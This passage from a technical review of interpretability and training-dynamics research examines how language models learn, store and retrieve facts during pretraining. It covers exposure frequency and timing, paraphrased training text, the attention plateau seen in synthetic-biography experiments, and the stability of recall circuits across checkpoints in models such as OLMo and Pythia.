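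The model still answered correctly on many facts that were rare in a given language, including 209 below the cut-off in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to transfer from English. They were concentrated in relations such as continent and religion, whose answers come from a short list of names, so some may be lucky guesses. Languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, including citizenship, where a Catalan name like "Bulgària" resembles the English one.

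Most of this transfer seems to happen early. Within 20,000 steps, the model could already answer more than 60% of the questions about rare facts that it eventually got right in Arabic, Greek and Korean. To look for a mechanism, the group compared the model's internal vectors for each question and its English translation. The vectors were more alike for rare facts that the model knew than for those it didn't. But this difference became clear and lasting only after about 50,000 steps, when many of the answers were already correct, so growing similarity can't fully explain the early successes.

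Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show that frequency itself causes recall. A frequently mentioned city also has more related text around it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that related text matters. The researchers inserted documents into the 50-billion-token midtraining of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Including a new scientific paper in the training data raised its log likelihood by 0.0232 per token compared with a matched paper left out. But the papers left out had also gained 0.0421 over a run with no insertions, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers.

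Their experiment also varied the number of copies, which a study of existing text can't do. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. The effect measures how well the model predicts a document's text, and only indirectly whether it has learned the document's facts.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often an entity appeared in the original pretraining data also affected later learning. Models trained further on updated documents briefly improved on facts about common entities but learned little about rare ones. In one run of 100 passes over the documents, factual recall peaked by the fifth pass and then collapsed, while the model's predictions of the documents kept improving before levelling off. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning facts.

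### Early and late exposures

With frequency held constant, a model might learn facts more easily at some stages of training than at others, and it might also retain facts from some stages better.

The evidence is divided on how a model's ability to learn new facts changes during pretraining. Chang's group found no increase in the gain per insertion between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, even with the same learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) at each checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint, so small models may need some training before they absorb facts steadily. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* that the ability to acquire and retain new knowledge declines as pretraining advances. They link this decline to models using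 a narrower range of their "memory sources", and found that making inactive sources more active improved learning. If both results hold, a small model would learn new facts best after the unstable start and before the decline, but neither study locates such a peak.

Researchers agree more about the advantage of data seen late in training. In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues treat it as a general rule that later data has more influence on a model. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on the inserted texts only early remembered them worse than models trained on them late. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) found the same pattern in fine-tuning with a constant learning rate, where the median memorization score was 3.68 for early placement, 8.74 for middle placement and 13.29 for late placement.

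Pretraining runs usually lower the learning rate over time, however, which weakens late exposures. Banaei's experiment separates this from forgetting. The finished model remembered early and late documents about equally well, as if it had forgotten nothing. Checkpoints saved along the way gave a different picture:

| Placement of the single copy | Peak effect per token | Share left at the end |
|---|---|---|
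| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying across each row gives 0.018 both times. Early documents had a much larger initial effect on the model but most of it faded, while the smaller effect of late documents had little time to fade. These differences happened to cancel out with a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, and Banaei and colleagues warn that a different schedule could give a different result. Their checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and missed the true peaks, so the model probably retained a smaller share of the initial effect than these percentages indicate.

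Their data allow a rough check on Chang's fitted line. Pooled over all placements, 19% of the effect was left after 12,000 to 16,000 updates, or about 25 to 34 billion tokens. The fitted line for identical passages gives roughly 14% at that distance. The models, texts and schedules all differ, but the line seems to hold well beyond the range Chang's group measured. It is still unknown whether the line continues to zero.

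*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which trained models to retrieve web pages from memory, found that forgetting followed the total learning rate applied since an exposure, which may be a better measure than the number of steps. The learning rate during the exposure also mattered. When two groups of exposures were followed by nearly the same total learning rate, the group shown at 79% of the peak rate improved retrieval by 6.2 percentage points, and the group shown at 35% improved it by 0.3. The best time to show the model something was late in the run, but while the rate was still high enough for it to learn.

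*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) calculates that a schedule that treats all data equally would need the learning rate to fall very quickly, which is impractical. It also argues that some forgetting is useful in pretraining, because early updates become less relevant as the rest of the model's weights change.

*LMEnt* found that the largest share of facts was learned in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This might be partly because the schedule reduced forgetting at the end. Facts just below the threshold could cross it once later updates stopped disturbing them, even if those facts were not unusually concentrated in the final data. OLMo's English accuracy, by contrast, had nearly levelled off by step 50,000, so late learning of this kind may depend on which facts a study tests and how long the run is.

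### Repetition, paraphrase and restatement

Chang's result on paraphrases seems to conflict with earlier work. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) recommends rewriting pretraining data in varied forms so that models can extract what they store. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that paraphrasing raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies.

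Lee and colleagues think batch size explains the conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, and Chang's group used 2,048. When Lee's group trained OLMo 2 models in small batches, repeating a document helped for about 20 exposures and then made the models worse, while paraphrases kept them improving for about 40. In larger batches, the additional general text also prevented this decline, and paraphrasing lost its advantage. This explanation is plausible, but the two earlier studies also used different measures.

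The group then compared paraphrases with fuller restatements of the same material as a textbook chapter, a blog post, and questions and answers. It used 36 papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended. In the test closest to real pretraining, OLMo 2 7B resumed from step 925,000 for 100 steps with a batch of 1,024 sequences:

| Inserted text | Log probability of the answer | Multiple-choice accuracy |
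|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Originals only | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Originals, paraphrases and restatements | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Restatements only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The model trained only on restatements chose the right multiple-choice answer most often, yet gave the expected wording the lowest probability of the four trained models. Its ranking on a learning curve would therefore depend on whether the curve measured multiple-choice accuracy or log probability. The benefit of restatement grew with model size and was small at 1 billion parameters.

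*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) has the model devise its own ways of studying each document, such as placing historical events on a timeline. But varied training text helps only if it covers the way people will later ask for the facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, writing 5% of the new facts as requests raised accuracy on list questions from 0.000 to 0.381 for other facts that the model had seen only as statements. Using ordinary paraphrases for that 5% raised it to only 0.003.

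Presenting a fact in varied contexts can also delay learning. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, trained four-layer transformers on 100 artificial facts embedded in ten kinds of context. The more contexts a fact appeared in, the longer models took to learn to recall it in those contexts. In some settings, though, models that had seen each fact in only one or two contexts never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained. An intermediate amount of variety worked best when training was short.

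The wording of later facts also affects how well a model retains earlier ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact and then ten others. The model answered questions about the first fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, compared with 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. The wording of the first fact made little difference. Even with repeated statements, the typical signal for the first fact stayed above its original level, so a wrong answer did not mean that the model had completely forgotten the fact.

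### Which weights changed?

Nearly all these experiments record only the training data and how the model's answers change. They can't show where a fact is stored, because two models with identical learning curves could have stored it in different layers.

Lee's group, a partial exception, compared the feed-forward weights of the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. The weights changed most in the middle and final layers, and less in between, at roughly layers 16 to 24. This pattern was stronger when the model trained on restatements than when it trained on repeated originals. Paraphrases changed the weights most overall, though the model learned less from them than from restatements.

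These measurements cover 36 documents at once and exclude attention. They also show only how far weights moved, and weights can move far without storing a fact. Chang's insertions are better suited to finding the weights behind a particular fact, because the group knew what was in the batch before each jump in probability. But the published analysis tracks only the probabilities, so it doesn't show which part of the update caused the jump or which later changes gradually undid it.

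## What must form before a model can store and recall facts?

Chang's group inserted its passages into models that had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. A model with random weights can't yet carry information from a name to the place where it predicts an answer, and it may have to learn to do this before it can learn much about anyone. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this early period in *How do language models learn facts?* by training small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people.

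### Separating facts from general statistics

Each person in the dataset has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program fills in a sentence template for each attribute and shuffles the six sentences. It chooses the attributes independently, so a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. Every sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", so researchers can test recall at any checkpoint by checking whether the model predicts "Shanghai". For each person, they held out 5 of the 25 templates per attribute from training and tested only on those, so a model could not succeed by reciting sentences from training.

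A model can predict these values better than chance without information about any individual. For example, there are 800 possible birthplaces, and a model that has learned only this list will give each a probability of 1/800, for a loss of $\ln 800 \approx 6.7$. Zucchet and colleagues averaged this loss over all six attributes and called the average the no-knowledge baseline. A model can get below this baseline only by using information about particular people.

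### Three phases

The main model had 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Its loss on the attributes first dropped quickly to the baseline, as it learned which values were possible for each attribute. The loss then stayed there for a long time. In the third phase it fell again, as the model began to link names to values.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. With 64,000 people and 128 biographies per step, each person appears about once every 500 steps. Zucchet and colleagues think the model may need to see several biographies of one person before it can detect that the values belong to that person, and the near-proportional growth supports this. They also consider that training may get stuck near a flat region of the loss. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, and in models of up to 400 million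 parameters.

### Attention before associations

According to Geva's group, attention carries information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt during recall. During training, the error signal travels the same path backwards. If the model attends only weakly to the name when it predicts "Shanghai", little of the error signal reaches the name's position, and the feed-forward layers there get poor information about what to store. Zucchet and colleagues proposed that the plateau lasts until the model has learned to connect the two positions through attention.

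They tested this with what they call attention patching, which intervenes during training rather than on a finished model. They trained a reference model and saved copies at several steps. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved copy produced for the same text. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from every other position. The new model computed everything else itself.

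When the new model used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau, it had no plateau of its own. The patterns improved mostly during the plateau, when the reference model still had no measurable information about individuals, so the benefit can't come only from facts that leaked through the patterns. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the attribute and little to the name. Those words are enough to reach the baseline.

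The experiment shows that attention patterns held learning back, but it is less clear which circuit was missing. Attention from the point of prediction to the name grew throughout the plateau, which suggests that the model lacked the step that extracts the answer. The group acknowledges that this part of the evidence is correlational. First-layer attention that gathers the parts of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, perhaps because the group's data made it useful unusually early. A recurrent network, which has no attention, also plateaued, so the general requirement seems to be some way of carrying the name forward to the point of prediction.

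*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found a similar plateau in Pythia models trained on biographies, and attributes it to differences in how fast models learn about different tokens. Template words are common, and models learn them first. When the plateau began, what the models had learned about name tokens had barely changed since the start of training. Both explanations could be right, since a model that has learned only the templates will attend to the templates. But in the patching experiment, the new model had to learn every name from scratch, and supplying the attention patterns still removed the plateau. This suggests that routing was the main obstacle there.

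There is less direct evidence that the facts then accumulate in feed-forward layers. When Zucchet and colleagues later fine-tuned a model on new people, it lost facts about the old ones while its attention patterns barely changed. A small feed-forward network with no attention showed similar losses. This makes feed-forward storage likely, but attention patching fixes only which tokens each head attends to. The matrices that transform what the head copies can still change. Nichani's group proved that those matrices can store facts too, and embeddings can also store them.

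### Why uneven data shortens the plateau

If all facts use the same routing, a model could learn it from a few people who appear often. Zucchet and colleagues made the probability of choosing the $i$-th person proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so everyone is equally common when $\alpha = 0$. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

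The drawback is that the model learns slowly about the rare people in the third phase. The group therefore tried a schedule that trains on a subset first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, this reached an accuracy of 94.92%. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout did worse overall. It got 97.72% of their attributes right, which is only about 63% of the attributes of all 128,000. The schedule must have let the model learn quickly about the people added later.

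Zucchet and colleagues also trained a model on one set of people after another. It learned new sets faster as training went on, until the falling learning rate slowed it down, which fits the idea that the model reuses its routing. They also conclude that the final model retains nothing from data used before the end of the plateau. If so, exposures to a fact before that point may contribute nothing to how the model eventually stores it.

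### Stored but out of reach

The biographies in these experiments varied in wording and order because of an earlier result. Allen-Zhu and Li had trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people, and tested them on questions about the other half. When each person had one biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but got most of the test questions wrong. Even a 682-million-parameter model that had trained on each biography 1,350 times failed the test.

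Variation in the training text changed this:

| Biographies for each person | Accuracy on people not used in fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers (probes) on the models' final-layer vectors, keeping each model frozen except for a small adjustment to its embeddings. They tried to read all six attributes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute appeared. With a single fixed biography per person, the probe for employer was about 2% accurate until the token immediately before the employer, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five shuffled wordings per person, the probes could read nearly all six attributes at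 the first point, before the text had given any of them.

When biographies list attributes in a fixed order, the employer always follows the name, birth date, birthplace, university and major, and the model can use all of these as its cue. But a question includes only the name. Birth dates, which came directly after the name, were the only attribute that models could often give when asked, with 33% accuracy. Shuffling the attributes leaves the name as the only consistent cue.

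Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by keeping certain sentences in ordered pairs, such as university before major. Probes could then read the second attribute of a pair much more easily once the first had appeared. These probes show where in the text a fact becomes readable, not which weights store it. Both kinds of model had the employers stored somewhere in their weights, but they needed different text to recall them.

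Including the questions in pretraining changed the order of learning. When 80% of the training entries were questions and answers about half the people, even a model that saw only one fixed biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. The model first learned the answers it was trained on, then the biographies of the same people. It later learned the other people's biographies, and finally became able to answer questions about them.

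Varied biographies for some people also made facts about others easier to extract. Zucchet and colleagues think their work on uneven data partly explains this, because people who appear often help the model build routing that it can use for everyone. A model that can extract single facts can't necessarily combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on varied biographies answered direct questions almost perfectly, but their accuracy stayed at chance on questions that needed two or three facts.

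### The state just before the answer

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* separates storage from extraction more cleanly, because its two models were trained identically on the target facts. These facts were sentences about fictional countries, such as "The capital of X is Y". The statement-only model scored zero on the list form "- Capital of X:", but 0.948 when only the colon was changed to "is". Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy rose with the number of words at the end of the request that matched the training sentence, from 2% for one word to 97% for four.

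The researchers ran the failing list prompt through Pythia-410M and replaced the vector at its last token with one from another prompt. The table shows how often the model then produced the right capital, depending on where in the network they replaced the vector.

| Source of the replacement vector | Entering layer 4 | Entering layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the same fact | 0.963 | 0.779 |
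| Statement about another country's capital | 0.951 | 0.701 |
| Statement about a currency | 0.946 | 0.757 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.734 | 0.018 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The new vector came from a prompt about another country, so it can't have supplied the missing capital. The right answer must have come from the rest of the model, and the new vector made it accessible. Replacing the vector at the country's name instead had no effect, so the failure did not occur there. Making the original replacement in reverse reduced accuracy on the statement form from 0.997 to 0.023.

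The weather prompt works at layer 4, even though it contains no country, because much of the effect there still comes from the last token. At the bottom of the network, the replacement amounts to changing that token from a colon to "is". By layer 6, the vector is useful only if it comes from a prompt that names an entity, though it can be the wrong entity.

The vector at this position during training also matters. While a model was learning the new statements, the researchers shifted the vector before each answer towards the one that other request forms produce. They then tested the model normally on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate the shift. Its accuracy was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after training without a shift and 0.100 after training with a random one. The vector before the answer seems to become part of the cue for the fact, much as the earlier sentences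 did in the fixed biographies.

All this makes it harder to date when a model learned a fact. Training four times as long on the statements left accuracy on the list form at 0.000, so a study that tested only with lists would never have found a date. If unrelated training later taught the model to handle lists, hundreds of facts could seem to be learned at once without any change in the weights that store them. The first reliable answer therefore shows that the model had stored the fact by then, possibly much earlier. A test in the wording of the training text should give a closer estimate.

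The size of the problem depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.603 on the list form without any special training. The experiments taught facts to pretrained models in short runs of artificial sentences, and the researchers caution that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms.

### When can fine-tuning unlock a stored fact?

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) explains mathematically why questions about some facts can make others accessible. Its model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and learns subject-answer pairs for a single relation. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains interchangeable phrases for that relation, such as "was born in" and "hails from". A frequent fact appears with $K$ of these phrases and a rare one with only one. Each pretraining sentence consists of irrelevant context, a subject,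 a phrase and an answer. A question has only the subject and a token that marks the question format.

The proof relies on strong assumptions: all token embeddings are orthogonal and very long, the second feed-forward matrix is fixed, and the model receives no information about word order. Under these conditions, attention learns within two training steps to ignore the irrelevant context, and the feed-forward layer then learns the facts. Zucchet's experiments showed the same order, but the proof's training schedule uses a specially chosen learning rate for those first two steps, so the order in the proof may partly result from that choice.

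After pretraining, the feed-forward layer produces the answer from the subject and the phrase together, and a question lacks the phrase. Fine-tuning solves this by making the format token activate the features of the phrases. It doesn't have to revisit every fact, but its examples must together cover the phrases through which the model learned them. If fine-tuning uses $n$ questions about frequent facts, with $n$ at least a constant times $|\mathcal{R}|$, then after a suitable number of steps the error rate on the remaining facts satisfies

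$$\text{error} \le |\mathcal{R}|\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2|\mathcal{R}|^2}\right)$$

The exponential bounds the chance that a given phrase is insufficiently covered, and the factor in front extends the bound to all the phrases. With 100 phrases, if each frequent fact appeared with 5 of them in pretraining, 8,000 questions bring the bound down to about 0.5%. If each appeared with 10, the same bound requires only 2,000 questions, so doubling the number of phrases per fact in pretraining cuts the number of fine-tuning questions needed by three-quarters.

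Xu and Chen also prove that extraction can fail if $nK/|\mathcal{R}|$ is below a certain constant, even though the model has stored the facts. The theorem provides little information between these two regimes. With 1,000 questions and $K = 5$, for example, the upper bound on the error rate is about 29, but an error rate can never exceed 1.

In their experiments, GPT-2 models trained on films and their directors answered more questions about unseen films when pretraining used more phrases or fine-tuning used more questions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals. Its accuracy was 26.4% when the questions concerned places with many Wikipedia page views and 20.9% when they concerned places with few. This result is weaker support, because page views only roughly indicate how many ways a fact appeared.

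Routing can also form after facts are stored. Huang and colleagues started with a feed-forward layer that already contained all the facts, and trained only attention on a new task. The model saw two people with their countries and had to infer that the relation was nationality before answering for a third person. The number of training examples it needed grew only polylogarithmically with the number of stored facts, and eight were often enough in their experiments. A model can therefore learn a new route to stored facts from few examples. This is compatible with the plateau, because their proof used a memory built by hand, so the model never had to learn facts without routing.

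### Does natural pretraining follow the same order?

In the biography experiments, a model has to learn routing from the same sentences that contain the facts. Ordinary text gives a model many other reasons to carry information from a name to a later word, such as predicting what a character does next. Common facts could also build the routing for rare ones, as facts about the most frequent people did in Zucchet's data. Most facts would then show no plateau of their own. Chang's results fit this, since the models' probabilities rose soon after a passage was first inserted. However, those results do not show how the routing had formed.

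*What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) changed the order of learning in models trained on general text. Two 350-million-parameter models received the same 3 billion tokens of pretraining, but one received early examples that exercise a circuit for finding and copying information from the prompt. Both then trained on the same new facts, and the model given the early examples improved more at recalling those facts. After a further stage, it answered both versions of a paired question correctly in 5.26% of cases, compared with 3.39% for the other model. The comparison shows that learning to route information early can help a model store facts later, even outside artificial biographies. The evidence for Zucchet's account is still indirect, because this circuit copies information from the prompt and does not extract facts from the weights.

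*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identified three learning phases in controlled training and found the same structure in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, the task was to compare entities, not to recall facts about them.

Studies of continued pretraining disagree about how stable the routing is. Kendiukhov summarizes research on the circuits that models use for new facts, an approach developed in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025). In this research, extraction in the middle and upper layers develops before the lower layers enrich the subject's vector, so routing again forms first. But *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that the connections most important for recall changed substantially between passes over the data. Models may therefore have to rebuild parts of their routing repeatedly,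 though ranking connections by importance could also exaggerate the change if several routes lead to the same answer.

Natural facts also differ in ways that the biographies were designed to exclude. *LMEnt* found that learning progressed differently for different relations, such as country and religion, and that a fact's frequency alone did not determine when a model learned or forgot it. It is therefore unlikely that all facts share a single plateau.

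Varying the wording of facts has had mixed results at scale. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports following Allen-Zhu and Li's advice to rewrite factual documents when pretraining a model with 80 billion parameters. At first, rewriting only the most useful sources, mainly encyclopedias, did not bring the expected gains on factual questions in longer runs. Extending the rewriting to a broader set of web documents raised the score on one test by about 3 percentage points in a short run. If the web already describes many of these facts in several ways, rewriting should help less than it did with the biographies.

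## Do the components that recall facts stay the same during training?

A model may use different attention heads and feed-forward layers to recall the same fact early and late in training. If so, a layer that causal tracing identifies in the finished model may not be the one the model used when it learned the fact. Researchers have tested this by identifying the components used for recall at many training checkpoints and comparing them.

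### Forty snapshots of OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues followed 160 facts in ten relations through the training of OLMo-7B, using 40 checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 200,000, plus the final model. Seven relations, with 113 facts, mostly concern places, such as the city a landmark stands in. The other three, with 47 facts, have people's names as answers, such as the director of a film. The researchers included a fact only if the final model gave the first token of the right answer a probability above 75%. Accuracy therefore had to reach 100% by the end of training, and the set can't include any fact that OLMo learned and then permanently lost.

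Accuracy first reached 80% at step 25,000 (104 billion tokens) on the location facts and at step 70,000 (293 billion tokens) on the name facts. The researchers think names took longer because the training data contains more prominent people than prominent places, which makes it harder to pick the right one. A simpler reason may be that the subjects and answers of the name facts appear less often in text. In the researchers' own counts from a searchable text corpus, they occurred about 2,000 times each on average, compared with about 92,000 for those of the location facts.

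Activation patching at 41 checkpoints would have taken too much computation, so the group used information flow routes, a method that needs less. It starts from the model's output for one token and works backwards. At each step it estimates how much each incoming vector contributed, keeps the contributions above a cutoff, and continues from those. The heads and feed-forward layers that remain form the circuit for that token. The method doesn't switch any components off, so it shows which ones contributed to an answer but not whether the answer depended on them.

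Each component then received a role, according to where it appeared:

| Role | An attention head qualifies if it appears in more than 10% of the circuits for |
|---|---|
| General | all tokens in the sentences |
| Entity | tokens of the subjects and answers |
| Relation-answer | answer tokens in one relation |
| Answer-specific | answer tokens of one fact |

Each component got the broadest role it qualified for, or counted as inactive if it qualified for none. During training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. The model thus began with heads that it used for almost everything and added more specialized ones later.

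To measure stability, the group compared the set of heads $A$ that had a role at one snapshot with the set $B$ that had it in the final model:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

General heads overlapped strongly with the final set throughout. For answer-specific heads, the overlap was only 0.2 even at the last snapshot. At that overlap, two sets of 99 heads would share 33, compared with about ten for two random sets. But more than two-thirds of training lies between the last snapshot (step 200,000) and the final model (step 651,581), so the low overlap can't show whether these heads change quickly or slowly.

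Neighbouring snapshots are more informative, since only about 21 billion tokens separate them. Hakimi's group found that, from one snapshot to the next, general heads kept their role 95% of the time, relation-answer heads 72%, and answer-specific heads 48%.

The definitions probably account for some of this difference. A general head must appear in many circuits, so gaining or losing a few won't change its role. An answer-specific head may qualify by appearing in the circuit for a single token, so a small fluctuation around the cutoff can give it the role or remove it. Between steps 100,000 and 200,000, heads switched between inactive and answer-specific more than 400 times in each direction, which suggests that many crossed the cutoff repeatedly. The study used one prompt template per relation. Comparing two wordings at a single checkpoint would show how much turnover occurs without any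 training.

### Are feed-forward layers more stable?

Hakimi and colleagues also report that feed-forward layers were more stable than attention heads. All 32 layers contributed to answers, and most started in the general role. Many moved to the relation-answer role between steps 35,000 and 40,000, but layers from the middle of the network upwards almost never switched roles.

The comparison is uneven because each attention head counts as one unit, but so does each feed-forward layer, which has thousands of neurons. A whole layer will contribute to almost every prediction, even if the neurons responsible differ each time. The researchers also set the threshold for feed-forward layers at 90% instead of 10%. They acknowledge that both choices may make these layers look more general than they are, and they lacked the computing resources to study single neurons. Treating all 32 heads in a layer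 as one unit would have been fairer, and it might have made attention look stable too.

Even if a component's role were perfectly stable, its weights could still change. OLMo learned many of the name facts between steps 25,000 and 70,000. If it stored them in feed-forward layers, the contents of those layers changed while the layers kept contributing to the same predictions. The small memory matrix used earlier to explain ROME behaves this way. Changing the Space Needle's city from Seattle to Paris alters what the matrix returns, but the matrix is just as active as before. The finding therefore shows which layers the model uses, but not whether a fact stays in the same weights once it is written into a layer.

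### New facts in a trained model

*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* examined continued pretraining, a later stage in which a finished model trains on new text. The researchers trained four small models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times. About a fifth were real celebrities with made-up attributes, and the rest were fictional.

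At each checkpoint, the researchers looked for the circuit that recalls a person's city, field of study or employer. They treated the model as a graph, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into a later component. An edge matters if the answer gets worse when that edge carries the output from a prompt about someone else. Testing every edge would be slow, so they estimated its effect with gradients:

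$$S(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ on the original prompt, and $z'_u$ is its output on the other prompt. The first factor is the change the swap would make to $u$'s output, and the second is how sensitive the loss $L$ is to component $v$'s input. The researchers averaged this sensitivity over $m = 5$ points on the path from the other prompt's embeddings, $z'$, to the original prompt's, $z$. They then kept a fixed number of top-scoring edges for each model, 8,000 of 32,491 in GPT-2 Small and 50,000 of 886,597 in Phi-1.5, and aimed for circuits that reached over 70% of the full model's performance. Because the number of edges was fixed, the analysis can't show whether circuits grow.

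To measure whether importance becomes concentrated in fewer edges, the researchers converted the scores into shares $P(e)$ that add up to one and calculated their entropy, $-\sum_e P(e) \ln P(e)$. Four edges with equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, which drops to 0.94 if one edge has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. In all four models, the entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown began at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models. An epoch is one pass through the biographies. The researchers call the period before the slowdown formation and the period after it optimization.

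The circuits also became steadily more similar to the final circuit. This is weak evidence that they were stabilizing, because even a set of edges that drifted at random would grow more similar to its final state toward the end of training. The same caution applies to the OLMo overlaps.

In another experiment with GPT-2 Small, the researchers took the circuit's edges from one checkpoint and ran that fixed set with the weights from every other checkpoint. Every fixed set, including the one found before the model had trained on any biographies, improved during optimization but not during formation. The sets from after the turning point ended up performing 54% better on average than those from before it. Recall therefore improved partly because the model used better connections, and partly because the weights changed inside components that were already connected.

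The paper's third finding is that extraction in the upper layers develops before enrichment in the lower ones, the deep-to-shallow order mentioned earlier. The evidence for early extraction comes from counting attention heads. During formation, heads that draw mainly on the subject's name rose from almost none, while heads that draw mainly on the words for the relation became less common. Both changes occurred mostly in the middle and upper layers. The later development of enrichment is an inference. After the turning point, the circuit's structure was nearly constant but performance kept rising, and the answer became readable at the last token from the middle layers onwards. Either richer subject vectors or better extraction by the same heads would explain this, and the researchers did not measure the subject's vector separately.

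The models learned new attributes of celebrities faster than those of fictional people. The paper concludes that models learn facts more efficiently when the facts relate to ones they have already learned. The celebrities' distinctive names may also have helped. The fictional names were combined at random from fixed lists of first, middle and last names, so many of the 50,000 people shared parts of their names, and a model had to learn to tell them apart.

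The models probably recalled rare and common facts in much the same way but had stored less information about the rare ones. Circuits that the researchers found using people with only one biography worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits found using those frequently mentioned people. Both sets of circuits did poorly on the rare facts.

After GPT-2 Small was trained for ten more epochs on a new set of people, more than 60% of the edges in its circuits for the earlier facts had changed. Periodically mixing in some of the original biographies reduced forgetting.

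### The same algorithm in different heads

A model can replace the components it uses for a task and still perform it in the same way. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout their training on 300 billion tokens. They used the same kind of gradient scores, but searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance. In one task, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model must complete the sentence with "Mary".

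Heads that copy the right name to the end of the prompt appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at or just before the time the models became able to do the task. The timing was similar across model sizes. Later in training, some heads performed their original function less or stopped, but the models' performance did not fall. For example, another task required models to predict that a war ended in a later year than it began. Heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", contributed when the models first learned to do this. These heads later promoted the next item less, but the models remained just as good at the task.

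Tigges and colleagues examined the name task more closely and found that the overall algorithm stayed the same even as individual heads changed. They also found that small and large models used similar algorithms. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models, but some changed considerably even late in training.

None of their four tasks requires factual recall. In the name task, "Mary" is in the prompt and the model only has to select it. To say which city the Space Needle is in, a model also needs information stored in its weights. It could keep the same general procedure throughout training, first enriching the subject's vector and then extracting an attribute, while the weights that supply "Seattle" changed several times.

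Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful if the model still does the task badly. In the biography experiments from *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, the models could recall few of the new facts during the formation phase, so some of the early changes in their circuits may reflect the lack of any working circuit to find.

### Different random seeds

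Retraining a model with a different random seed gives it new starting weights, which helps show what depends on chance. Trott's *How a model got its weights* reviews comparisons of Pythia models trained with different seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of such models became similar early in training, then diverged, and later slowly grew similar again. The last phase was weaker or slower in smaller models.

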